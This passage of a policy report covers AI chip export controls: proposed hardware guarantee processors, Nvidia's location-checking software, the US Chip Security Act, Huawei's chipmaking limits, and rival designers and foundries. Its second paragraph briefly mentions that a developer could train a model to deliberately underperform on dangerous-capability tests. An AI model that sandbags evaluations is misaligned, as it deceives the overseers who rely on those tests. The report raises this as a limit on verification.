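*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single design that could do all four jobs. A second processor, called a guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and read everything that goes in or out. Both would be held in a sealed enclosure that erases their secret keys if anyone tries to open it. The guarantee processor could then certify that a model took fewer than, say, 10²⁶ operations to train without giving the exact number. Governments could change the rules through firmware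 updates, perhaps due every three months, and a chip that missed one would stop working.

The design would have to be open source so that rival states could check for themselves that it did nothing else. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Some claims would remain hard to verify even with perfect hardware. For example, a developer could train a model to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which is very difficult to detect while keeping the model private.

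### Nvidia's own monitoring software

Nvidia already offers a limited form of location checking. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, free software that customers can use to monitor their GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses data from servers and communication delays to assess whether chips are in authorised places. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). BIS could then audit the results.

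The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. If 100,000 of these were B200s, they would have the computing power of about 230,000 H100s, or 8 per cent of what Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2025. The software relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the H100 and H200. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses. The operator also has to run the software, and a company that knowingly bought smuggled chips would have a strong reason not to run it.

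Nvidia has also asked for information that no location check could provide. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that neoclouds must name their customers, and say how much capacity each one needs, before Nvidia allocates them chips. This requires no new hardware. Nvidia can insist on it because its chips are scarce and neoclouds have few other places to buy. If fifty companies sold comparable chips, a neocloud that wanted to keep its customer list private could buy from one that didn't ask for it.

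Some buyers may welcome the checks. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that the new export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would give location checks a basis in American law. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, described his original plan to Reuters in 2025: regulators would track exported chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up. Independent experts agreed that the tracking technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips.

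Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate version. The bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on controlled chips before export, and a year to study further mechanisms. It did not include the start-up lock. Foster now plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require chips to have a licence before they could connect.

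The later draft is more flexible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to track chips under it:

- **Facility inspections.** These work on old and new chips from any designer, but they take a lot of staff and show only what is in the building that day.
- **Company attestations.** These are cheap, but a dishonest owner can simply lie.
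- **Location signals.** A GPU would have to signal its location when it came online. This is the toughest option and the only one that needs support from the chip itself.

The Commerce Department might therefore be able to carry out the Act without any new hardware. That would save small chip designers engineering work, but officials relying on inspections and attestations would face much the same problems they had in the Megaspeed case.

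The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed it and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued for it. According to Tom's Hardware, he said Amazon could tell customers where a package was at any moment, so the most powerful AI chips should have tracking at least as good. Tracking chips is harder than this comparison suggests, because a smuggler would try to keep officials from finding the chip, while a courier scans a package to help it arrive.

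In November, Foster said Nvidia's engineers or other representatives had been less doubtful than the association. He recalled that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes his account more believable, at least for Nvidia's newer chips. The association could still be right about companies with fewer engineers or owners who actively resist tracking.

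By July 2026 the Act was one of three chip measures on their way into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection. The measures also had critics in the United States, where *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged Congress to leave them out to avoid harming the American AI chip industry.

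On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, supports all three measures. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Act was not yet law as of 5 December 2026.

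### China's questions about backdoors

Hardware mechanisms that reassure American officials may worry foreign buyers. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, a slower chip it had designed for China. The regulators cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, according to Fortune (2025). They also mentioned a proposal in Congress to require tracking on exported chips.

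Nvidia replied in a blog post in English and Chinese that its GPUs contained no backdoors (hidden ways in), kill switches or spyware. It urged American policymakers to drop proposals for building tracking or disabling features into chips, which it called a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", as 3DTested reported.

Nvidia's warning applies more strongly to remote licensing than to location verification. A flaw in a licensing system might let an attacker shut down thousands of chips. Location-verification firmware that only answers timing signals cannot stop a chip, although any added function gives attackers more to search for flaws. Part of the warning does not apply to Fleet Intelligence, because customers install it themselves and its code is public.

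The episode is weak evidence that tracking drives buyers away. As far as news reports show, the regulators gave no proof of a backdoor, and they were speaking for a government that wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. Chinese customers later bought $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in one quarter of 2026. But the episode does show that a proposal can arouse suspicion before anyone has built the mechanism. Buyers can't easily check what a closed chip contains, so Nvidia's denial may not have reassured Chinese customers.

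### How the number of designers matters

If Nvidia alone had put a mechanism in all its chips in the fourth quarter of 2025, it would have covered about 66 per cent of the new computing power in Epoch AI's figures. Adding Google's chips would have raised the share to 87 per cent, and adding those of AMD and Amazon would have raised it to 97 per cent. To reach that level, a government would have needed to deal with four companies, all of them American.

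A mechanism built into new chips would take time to cover most AI computing power, because older chips would lack it. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year and the designers kept their market shares, a mechanism in Nvidia's new chips would cover about 40 per cent of all AI computing power sold to date after one year and 55 per cent after two. If all four companies included the mechanism, the figures would be 58 and 82 per cent. Firmware updates could extend it to some older chips, but only if their owners installed the updates.

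Smuggling is mainly a problem for chips sold to outside customers. Among the companies in Epoch AI's figures that mostly sell their chips, Nvidia and AMD account for 96 per cent of the computing power, so mechanisms adopted by these two designers could cover most of the chips at risk. Google reportedly already tracks its TPUs across its own data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. That experience will become more relevant to export controls as other companies start buying TPUs.

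Each new designer adds engineering work, because its chips have their own firmware, keys and boot process. Suppose it costs $20 million to develop and test a mechanism for one family of chips. A company that sells four million chips pays $5 per chip, while a startup that sells 10,000 pays $2,000. A strict requirement could therefore help Nvidia against smaller rivals. The standard, open-source processor that Petrie and colleagues propose would reduce the burden, since startups could use it instead of designing their own.

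A shared design, or a single dominant designer, also means that one flaw could affect most of the world's AI chips. Ansari points to SGX, a protected area in Intel's ordinary processors, where researchers repeatedly found vulnerabilities. Companies can fix some flaws with a firmware update, but they can't change the circuits in chips they have already sold.

Using several independent designs reduces this risk for some purposes but not others. Suppose each design has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If every chip uses the same design, the mechanism has a 10 per cent chance of failing everywhere. If four designers each develop their own, the chance that all four fail is one in 10,000, but the chance that at least one fails is 34 per cent. Four designs are better for estimating how much computing power each country has, since most chips would still report correctly. A single well-tested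 design may be better for stopping smugglers, who could otherwise choose whichever chip has the flaw.

A chip registry depends less on the number of designers, because foundries and packaging companies could record each chip's identity before it ships, whoever designed it. According to a count cited by Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips more advanced than 14 nanometres in 2023. A registry would give inspectors a list of chips to look for, but they would still need location checks or visits to find out where the chips had gone.

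Buyers who dislike a mechanism can also look for a supplier that doesn't use it. If only Nvidia adopted the mechanism, a neocloud could turn to AMD, though AMD's smaller sales would limit how many buyers could switch. A law requiring the mechanism in all exported AI chips would remove that option and apply to new American designers too. It would not bind a foreign designer that uses a foreign foundry and foreign tools. Of the designers in Epoch AI's figures, only Huawei is trying to build such a supply chain, and it supplied 3 per cent of new computing power at the end of 2025.

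## China's own AI chip supply chain

Chinese companies that can't get enough American chips can buy from Huawei, the country's largest AI chip designer. Washington can't order Huawei or its Chinese suppliers to stop selling, so China's industry is the most direct test of whether restricted buyers can find substitutes in time. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's expected output, and many of the chips contain foreign parts that will be hard to replace.

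### Design

Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has about three quarters of the H100's speed. The newer Ascend 950 has only about half, because Huawei cut the processor from two dies of about 665 square millimetres to two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to reduce waste. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, whose less mature process would produce more defective dies at the larger size.

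Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in 4-bit calculations. Huawei tries to make up for this by linking more chips. One of its systems joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's equivalent, and a new one will join up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. In the larger system, data travelling between distant chips has to share connections with other traffic. Huawei hasn't published figures that show how much this slows the data down.

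Other Chinese designers are smaller than Huawei. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If they are about as fast as its main chip was in 2025, their combined computing power would equal that of around 125,000 H100s. Like Huawei, Cambricon needs SMIC's wafers and scarce HBM, so some of its growth could reduce Huawei's output.

Design software is a less visible weakness. Huawei said in 2023 that it and its Chinese partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above, well short of what Huawei's Ascend chips need. Engineers can keep using older American programs, but Huawei's plans to stack processor dies depend on better design tools, which don't yet exist.

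### Fabrication and lithography

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into each square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it uses older lithography machines and exposes the finest layers several times, with each exposure adding part of the pattern. The extra exposures take longer and make defects more likely. Turning a wafer into a finished Ascend chip takes around eight months, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware, compared with about three for similar processes at TSMC.

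Epoch AI expects China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive only after 2030. It thinks that until then SMIC will be limited to roughly a 5-nanometre process and TSMC will keep a twofold lead in density.

SMIC probably has enough wafers for Huawei. SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If only 40 per cent of them worked, the roughly 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need about 3,100 wafers a month, or 5 per cent of that capacity. SMIC also has to make phone processors and other companies' AI chips, but even a much worse yield would leave Huawei with room to grow. Huawei is also building its own factories and has a toolmaking company, SiCarrier. The Decoder, summarising SemiAnalysis's research, reported that these factories could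 match SMIC's capacity in 2026.

Huawei's past sales are weak evidence of what SMIC can do. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies made by TSMC, which Huawei had obtained through Sophgo. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million of these dies. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs, which have two dies each, and 600,000 older 910Bs, which have one. Those chips used about 2.4 million dies in total, so the stockpile could have supplied nearly all of them, even allowing for some losses in packaging. SMIC did make some of the dies, but the Ascend 950 is its first real test as Huawei's main supplier.

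### Memory

HBM is the part that limits Huawei most. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect around the start of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. It estimates the year's production from the memory available for each chip:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
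| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column is the number of chips multiplied by each model's speed. Foreign memory accounts for more than 40 per cent of the total. The figures for smuggling are speculative because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors.

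The 950PR and 950DT have the same processor dies but different memory. The 950PR's memory supplies 1.6 terabytes of data per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Slow memory is less of a problem when a model is processing a prompt, because this step involves many calculations on each piece of data. Huawei therefore saves its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for chips used to generate answers.

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, to increase the number of wafers it starts for HBM each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese HBM would then be enough for Ascend chips equivalent to about a million H100s a year, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. This slightly understates Chinese self-sufficiency, because it leaves out chips such as the 950PR that don't use HBM. If the 950PR's memory is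 Chinese, production of chips with only Chinese memory already equals about 2 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026.

Smuggling HBM could narrow Huawei's gap with Nvidia but would not close it. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could provide it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with 18 times as many Chinese HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be less than Nvidia makes in 2026, but still a very large amount of computing power if the concern is a fixed level of dangerous capability.

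### Packaging

China is strongest in packaging. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience assembling chips for foreign customers. Huawei will need them because it plans to make its chips four times as fast by 2028, but SMIC's next process adds only about 20 per cent to transistor density. Most of the remaining 3.3-fold improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

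After that, Huawei wants to stack processor dies vertically, which it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips and expects to use the technique in an Ascend in 2030. Phone chips are easier to stack because they are small. If 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, the same density of defects would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work but only about 1 per cent of the large ones. Testing the dies before stacking avoids some of this waste. Cooling two layers of a processor that draws hundreds of watts is also much harder than cooling a phone.

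China can still import many of the machines for this work. Besi, a leading maker of machines that bond dies together, made 45 per cent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year. But American controls cover some equipment for making the vertical connections between layers, and Huawei would need more of these connections to stack three or more dies.

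In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) note that Huawei presented a faster roadmap in September. They still think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, because Nvidia is also expected to stack processor dies in 2028, using a much denser process.

### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI has published two very different figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power. One, from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), is that mainland Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. This counts chips they bought from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, but not smuggled chips or those from other Chinese designers.

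The other figure, Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 10 per cent from customs records, covers all the computing power that ended up in China, whoever owned it. Smuggling probably explains a good part of the gap, because a smuggled server can appear in customs records if someone declares it to Chinese customs as an ordinary server. The gap of about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power was equal to about a million H100s at the end of 2025. Nanos and colleagues estimate that about 1.2 million H100s were smuggled, which is enough to cover the gap, although many may have arrived in 2026.

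Neither figure includes computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to a forecast reported by ServerNews, these will provide the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chinese companies are therefore renting more computing power abroad than Huawei makes in a year. The forecast came out in October, before the American rule on remote access, so the figure for 2027 may be too high.

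Chinese data centres are also smaller than the largest American ones. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the roofs, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and worked out how many chips of the right age would fill them. They estimated that the site was running about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equal to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The uncertainty in the Horinger estimate alone, 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, would put the share between 3 and 12 per cent.

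Huawei's Horinger site may not be China's largest. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, that has about 123,000 H100-equivalents and could have 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 for Horinger in early 2028.

Power is less of an obstacle for China than chips, because the country has abundant energy and can tolerate some inefficiency. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts of power supply for computing per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.3 kilowatts for Nvidia's H100 server before networking and storage.

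DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at its own data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). The order would equal about 80,000 H100s and is half the size of Epoch AI's estimate for total 950DT production in 2026. DeepSeek intends to run its models on the chips and has no current plans to train on them. In December, it said Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

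### Whether the controls strengthen Huawei

Jensen Huang's argument that export controls help China become self-reliant depends on money and software. Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, he told the Associated Press in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Some customers who can no longer buy from Nvidia now buy from Huawei, which expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026 and can spend it on better chips and factories. These customers also find faults in CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, and switching gets easier for later customers as Huawei fixes them. Eventually Huawei could compete with Nvidia outside China too.

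The opposing argument is that Huawei can't make enough chips for its existing customers, so blocking Nvidia lengthens the queue for Huawei's chips without increasing its output. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's production figures are consistent with this. The council also claimed that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That looks exaggerated, since Epoch AI puts the gap between the two companies in 2026 at about 25-fold.

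Manufacturing, rather than demand, seems to limit Huawei's AI chip sales. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told reporters in September 2026 that sales depended on how much Huawei could supply, and that it couldn't meet demand even within China (*徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达*, 2026). A company has reasons to boast about demand, but other evidence supports him. DeepSeek's installation has to wait for Huawei's factories, and Outlook Business reports that component shortages are holding those factories back. Half of Huawei's chips in 2026 also have slow memory, a compromise it would have little reason to make if it had enough HBM.

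Production has also followed the supply of parts. Huawei made about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, when the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20. Huawei had obtained many of the dies and much of the memory for those chips before the H20 ban, so the increase is weaker evidence for Huang's view than it looks. Huawei was still short of supply in 2026 when Nvidia was selling licensed chips to China, so Nvidia's sales seem to have added to China's computing power without taking customers that Huawei could have served.

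Huang's argument is stronger on software. Huawei's engineers couldn't get DeepSeek's R2 model to train on Ascend chips, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip division, says the software gap has narrowed greatly over the past 18 months, partly because leading developers now write more of their own low-level code in newer languages and rely less on CUDA. Xu expects many companies to train models on the 950DT in 2027. The Chinese company Meituan says it has already trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible.

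Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. If so, restrictions on Nvidia push Chinese developers to improve Huawei's software sooner. Those improvements will matter more once HBM is easier to get, because Huawei will have more chips to run the software on.

More revenue could also increase production in the long run by paying for factories and equipment. It is hard to say by how much, since the Chinese government supports the industry for its own reasons. Xu says China will not accept others deciding whether it can have chips. By the time the United States allowed H200 sales, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips instead. Lifting the controls is therefore unlikely to restore Nvidia's 95 per cent share or persuade China to stop building factories.

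On present evidence, controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment limit Huawei's output, while controls on finished chips also encourage Huawei's customers to improve its software, CANN. The United States could relax only the controls on finished chips to slow CANN's progress, but that would be a large concession, because the three million H200s in the council's example would give China more than three times the computing power that Huawei will produce in 2026.

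### Huawei's exports

A country that dislikes American conditions on Nvidia chips could buy from Huawei instead, but for now Huawei has few to sell. Xu said that Huawei had no plans for a full international expansion and was supplying very limited numbers to a few countries. The company puts Chinese customers first and sells abroad only to those who can't get another product or want an alternative supplier. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, concluded that AMD and Nvidia no longer had to worry.

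Even small exports could matter to a single country. If Huawei sent a tenth of its 2026 output abroad, the chips would be equivalent to 88,000 H100s, slightly more than Horinger has. Reporters asked Xu about Malaysia, which was reportedly considering the 910C for its national AI programme. Two months later, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent there, which gives Malaysian buyers another reason to consider Huawei.

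BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. The US government can't easily stop Huawei from shipping chips, but it can put pressure on a foreign data centre that also wants to buy from Nvidia. That pressure would matter less to a buyer that has already lost access to Nvidia.

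Xu expects the world's supply of AI hardware to catch up with demand around 2029, and China's supply perhaps later. Large exports before then would leave Chinese AI companies with fewer chips, so Beijing would have to decide that supplying foreign customers was worth the loss to domestic ones.

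## Whether successful new chip companies would weaken the controls

New chip companies would make it harder to track AI chips after they are sold. They would weaken manufacturing controls much less, as long as their factories depended on machines from the United States and its allies. A challenger can change who designs a chip, which foundry makes it, what memory and packaging it needs, or whose laws its maker must obey. AMD changes only the designer, and Samsung changes only the foundry when it makes a chip for Nvidia. Cerebras designs its own processors and also avoids high-bandwidth memory, while Huawei is trying to change all four.

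A new chip company counts as successful here if it sells enough to affect the market. AMD supplied 5 per cent of new computing power at the end of 2025. If the market kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a company needed to sell about 385,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 to match that share.

### Five companies in place of Nvidia

Suppose that five equal companies in the United States and allied countries had sold the chips that Nvidia sold in the fourth quarter of 2025, and that TSMC had made them all. Each would have had 13.1 per cent of the market:

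HHI by designer = 5 × 13.1² + 525 ≈ 1,400

The 525 points come from Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. The HHI for designers would have been about 1,400 instead of 4,800, too low for the market to count as highly concentrated under the US merger guidelines. The HHI for foundries would have stayed near 9,400, because TSMC would still have made 97 per cent of the computing power.

The export thresholds would work as before, though BIS would have more designs to check, and several companies, rather than one, might build slower chips for China. TSMC would still see every order. BIS might even learn more about the new designers than it knows about Nvidia, because foundries have to report on designers that BIS hasn't approved. Inspectors enforcing an agreed limit on AI development would watch the same factories and data centres.

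Control over chips would weaken once they left the factory. A government would have to deal with eight companies instead of four to get a tracking mechanism into 97 per cent of new computing power. A company's refusal to sell would also matter much less. A buyer that Nvidia turns away loses access to about two thirds of new computing power, whereas one turned away by any of the five companies would lose access to 13 per cent and could order similar chips from the other four.

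### Designers that still use TSMC

AMD is the largest established challenger that sells to any buyer. Oracle plans to begin installing an initial 50,000 of AMD's new MI450 chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. AMD's figures for a rack of 72 imply that each chip is about ten times as fast as an H100. Oracle's first batch would equal about 500,000 H100s in computing power, more than twice what AMD sold in the last quarter of 2025. Each MI450 has a TPP of about 156,000, more than 30 times the main American limit, so AMD's growth gives restricted buyers no legal way around the thresholds.

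OpenAI is a newer designer and could soon be a very large one. Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* says Broadcom expects demand from OpenAI for more than 5 gigawatts of custom chips in fiscal 2028. That is enough power to run about 3.9 million H100s in Nvidia's own servers, not counting cooling, and newer chips do more computation with the same power. But OpenAI's success would create little extra work for export officials, because TSMC reportedly makes the chip, BIS has already approved Broadcom as a designer, and OpenAI wants the chips for its own use in very large data centres.

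Cerebras is the most successful independent startup, though it is still small. It makes each processor from a whole wafer instead of cutting the wafer into dies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $211 million, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. That revenue would buy about 10,500 H100s at $20,000 each. According to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026), the company expects fourth-quarter revenue of $310–330 million, and a deal with Microsoft could add more from early 2027.

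Two thirds of Cerebras's revenue now comes from cloud and other services, and its hardware sales fell from $97 million to $69 million in a year. This shift makes its chips easier to track, because a company that rents out computing power from chips it keeps knows where those chips are. It still has to find out who its customers are.

The number of new designers the foundry checks can handle depends mainly on BIS's staff. If 100 startups each used one foundry, BIS would receive 400 reports on them a year, which does not seem unmanageable. But BIS has already had to extend its deadline for designers' applications once.

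### Cloud companies that sell their own chips

Google has become a much bigger challenger to Nvidia than any startup, and in 2026 it began selling TPUs as well as renting them out. The change began with Anthropic, which wanted at least a million TPUs, according to SemiAnalysis. By July 2026 Google was selling TPUs for customers to run on their own premises (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*), though it kept most of its TPUs for itself. Some TPUs now run in Meta's data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*).

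Two more large customers followed in late October. *AI: Google’s TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs and that Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them. In the same week, Anthropic's IPO filing linked roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments to TPUs. Amazon is also making its own chips more widely available, according to クラウド Watch's *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026).

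Morgan Stanley expects Google's direct TPU sales to reach $84 billion in 2027, according to 정 (2026), in *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다*. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, including a share of the server, Google would sell about 3.4 million TPUs to other companies, or about two fifths of the 8 million that DIGITIMES expects it to ship that year. At twice that price, it would still sell about 1.7 million.

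These sales do not weaken the thresholds or the foundry checks, because Google's latest TPUs are far above the limits and Broadcom still orders most of them from TSMC. But the sales do make TPUs harder to track. Epoch AI counts every TPU as Google's in its data on chip ownership, an assumption it plans to revisit as outside sales begin. Officials will have to revisit it too. To find out where TPUs are, they may need records from Google, Broadcom, cloud companies such as Oracle, and a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone that also sells TPUs.

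So far the buyers are Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Oracle, which are easy to identify because they are large American companies. Their chips could still be resold. CRN reports that Broadcom is working with the investment firms Blackstone and Apollo to make more than 20 gigawatts of computing power available to OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion of financing covers a 1-gigawatt project for Anthropic. If an AI company couldn't pay its debts, its lenders might have to sell a large number of chips quickly.

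Tracking chips will become harder if Google sells TPUs to many smaller cloud companies abroad. These companies could buy TPUs to avoid Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, and Google would find it harder to track chips in their data centres than in its own.

A second large seller could also supply China if Nvidia decided to stop shipping there. Google's sixth-generation TPU has a TPP of about 14,700 and a memory bandwidth of about 1,600 gigabytes per second. Both are within the limits for case-by-case licensing that BIS set in January 2026, though Google has not announced plans to sell these chips in China.

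### Samsung, Intel and new factories

A second large foundry would affect export controls more than another chip designer would. If TSMC, Samsung and Intel had each made a third of the chips other than Huawei's in the fourth quarter of 2025, the HHI for foundries would have been about 3,150 instead of 9,400. No foundry besides TSMC is close to a third yet.

Samsung has made the most progress. In August 2026 it reached full mass production of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, made on a 4-nanometre process (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung Foundry begins full mass production of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX chip*). Samsung also has a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips for the carmaker Tesla in Taylor, Texas. The factory there started production early (Farooqui, 2026, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*). The contract runs until the end of 2033, so it is worth about $2 billion a year,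 less than a tenth of what TSMC earns from AI chips.

Tesla is having both TSMC and Samsung make versions of its AI5 chip. Shilov (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*, reports that Samsung's version reached tape-out months after TSMC's. The chip is for self-driving systems (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*), so Tesla's order does not show that Samsung can replace TSMC for the largest data-centre processors.

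Samsung had orders from, or was in talks with, Google, Nvidia, Tesla, AMD and the Chinese carmaker BYD in June, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026). American export controls also cover this business, and since November they have generally required Samsung to get a licence before shipping BYD any advanced processor that BYD designed.

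Intel has less outside business. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said on 18 November that it had signed the first external customer for its 18A process (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). The customer will use 18A-P, an improved version that entered trial production in June. Intel has not disclosed the customer's name, the volume or the production date, so 박 (2026) concludes in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* that it is too early to judge what the deal is worth. Under a separate agreement, Microsoft will use Intel's EMIB packaging for chips it designs itself.

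Interest in Intel's next process, 14A, is greater. TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm* (2026) reports that all eight companies in its title are evaluating it. *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026) reports that some of Intel's customers are also considering prepayments or equity investments to secure capacity. These companies plainly want an alternative to TSMC, but evaluating 14A does not commit them to using it.

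Rapidus, a Japanese company with state backing, is further behind. In July 2026 it had about 60 potential customers, but none had committed to large orders, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). In November it was reportedly struggling to make working memory cells on its 2-nanometre process (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). It still plans to begin making standard chips between October 2027 and March 2028. But it has postponed full production of its AI data-centre chips until at least the 2028 fiscal year because their design kit is more complex (Faisal, 2026, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*).

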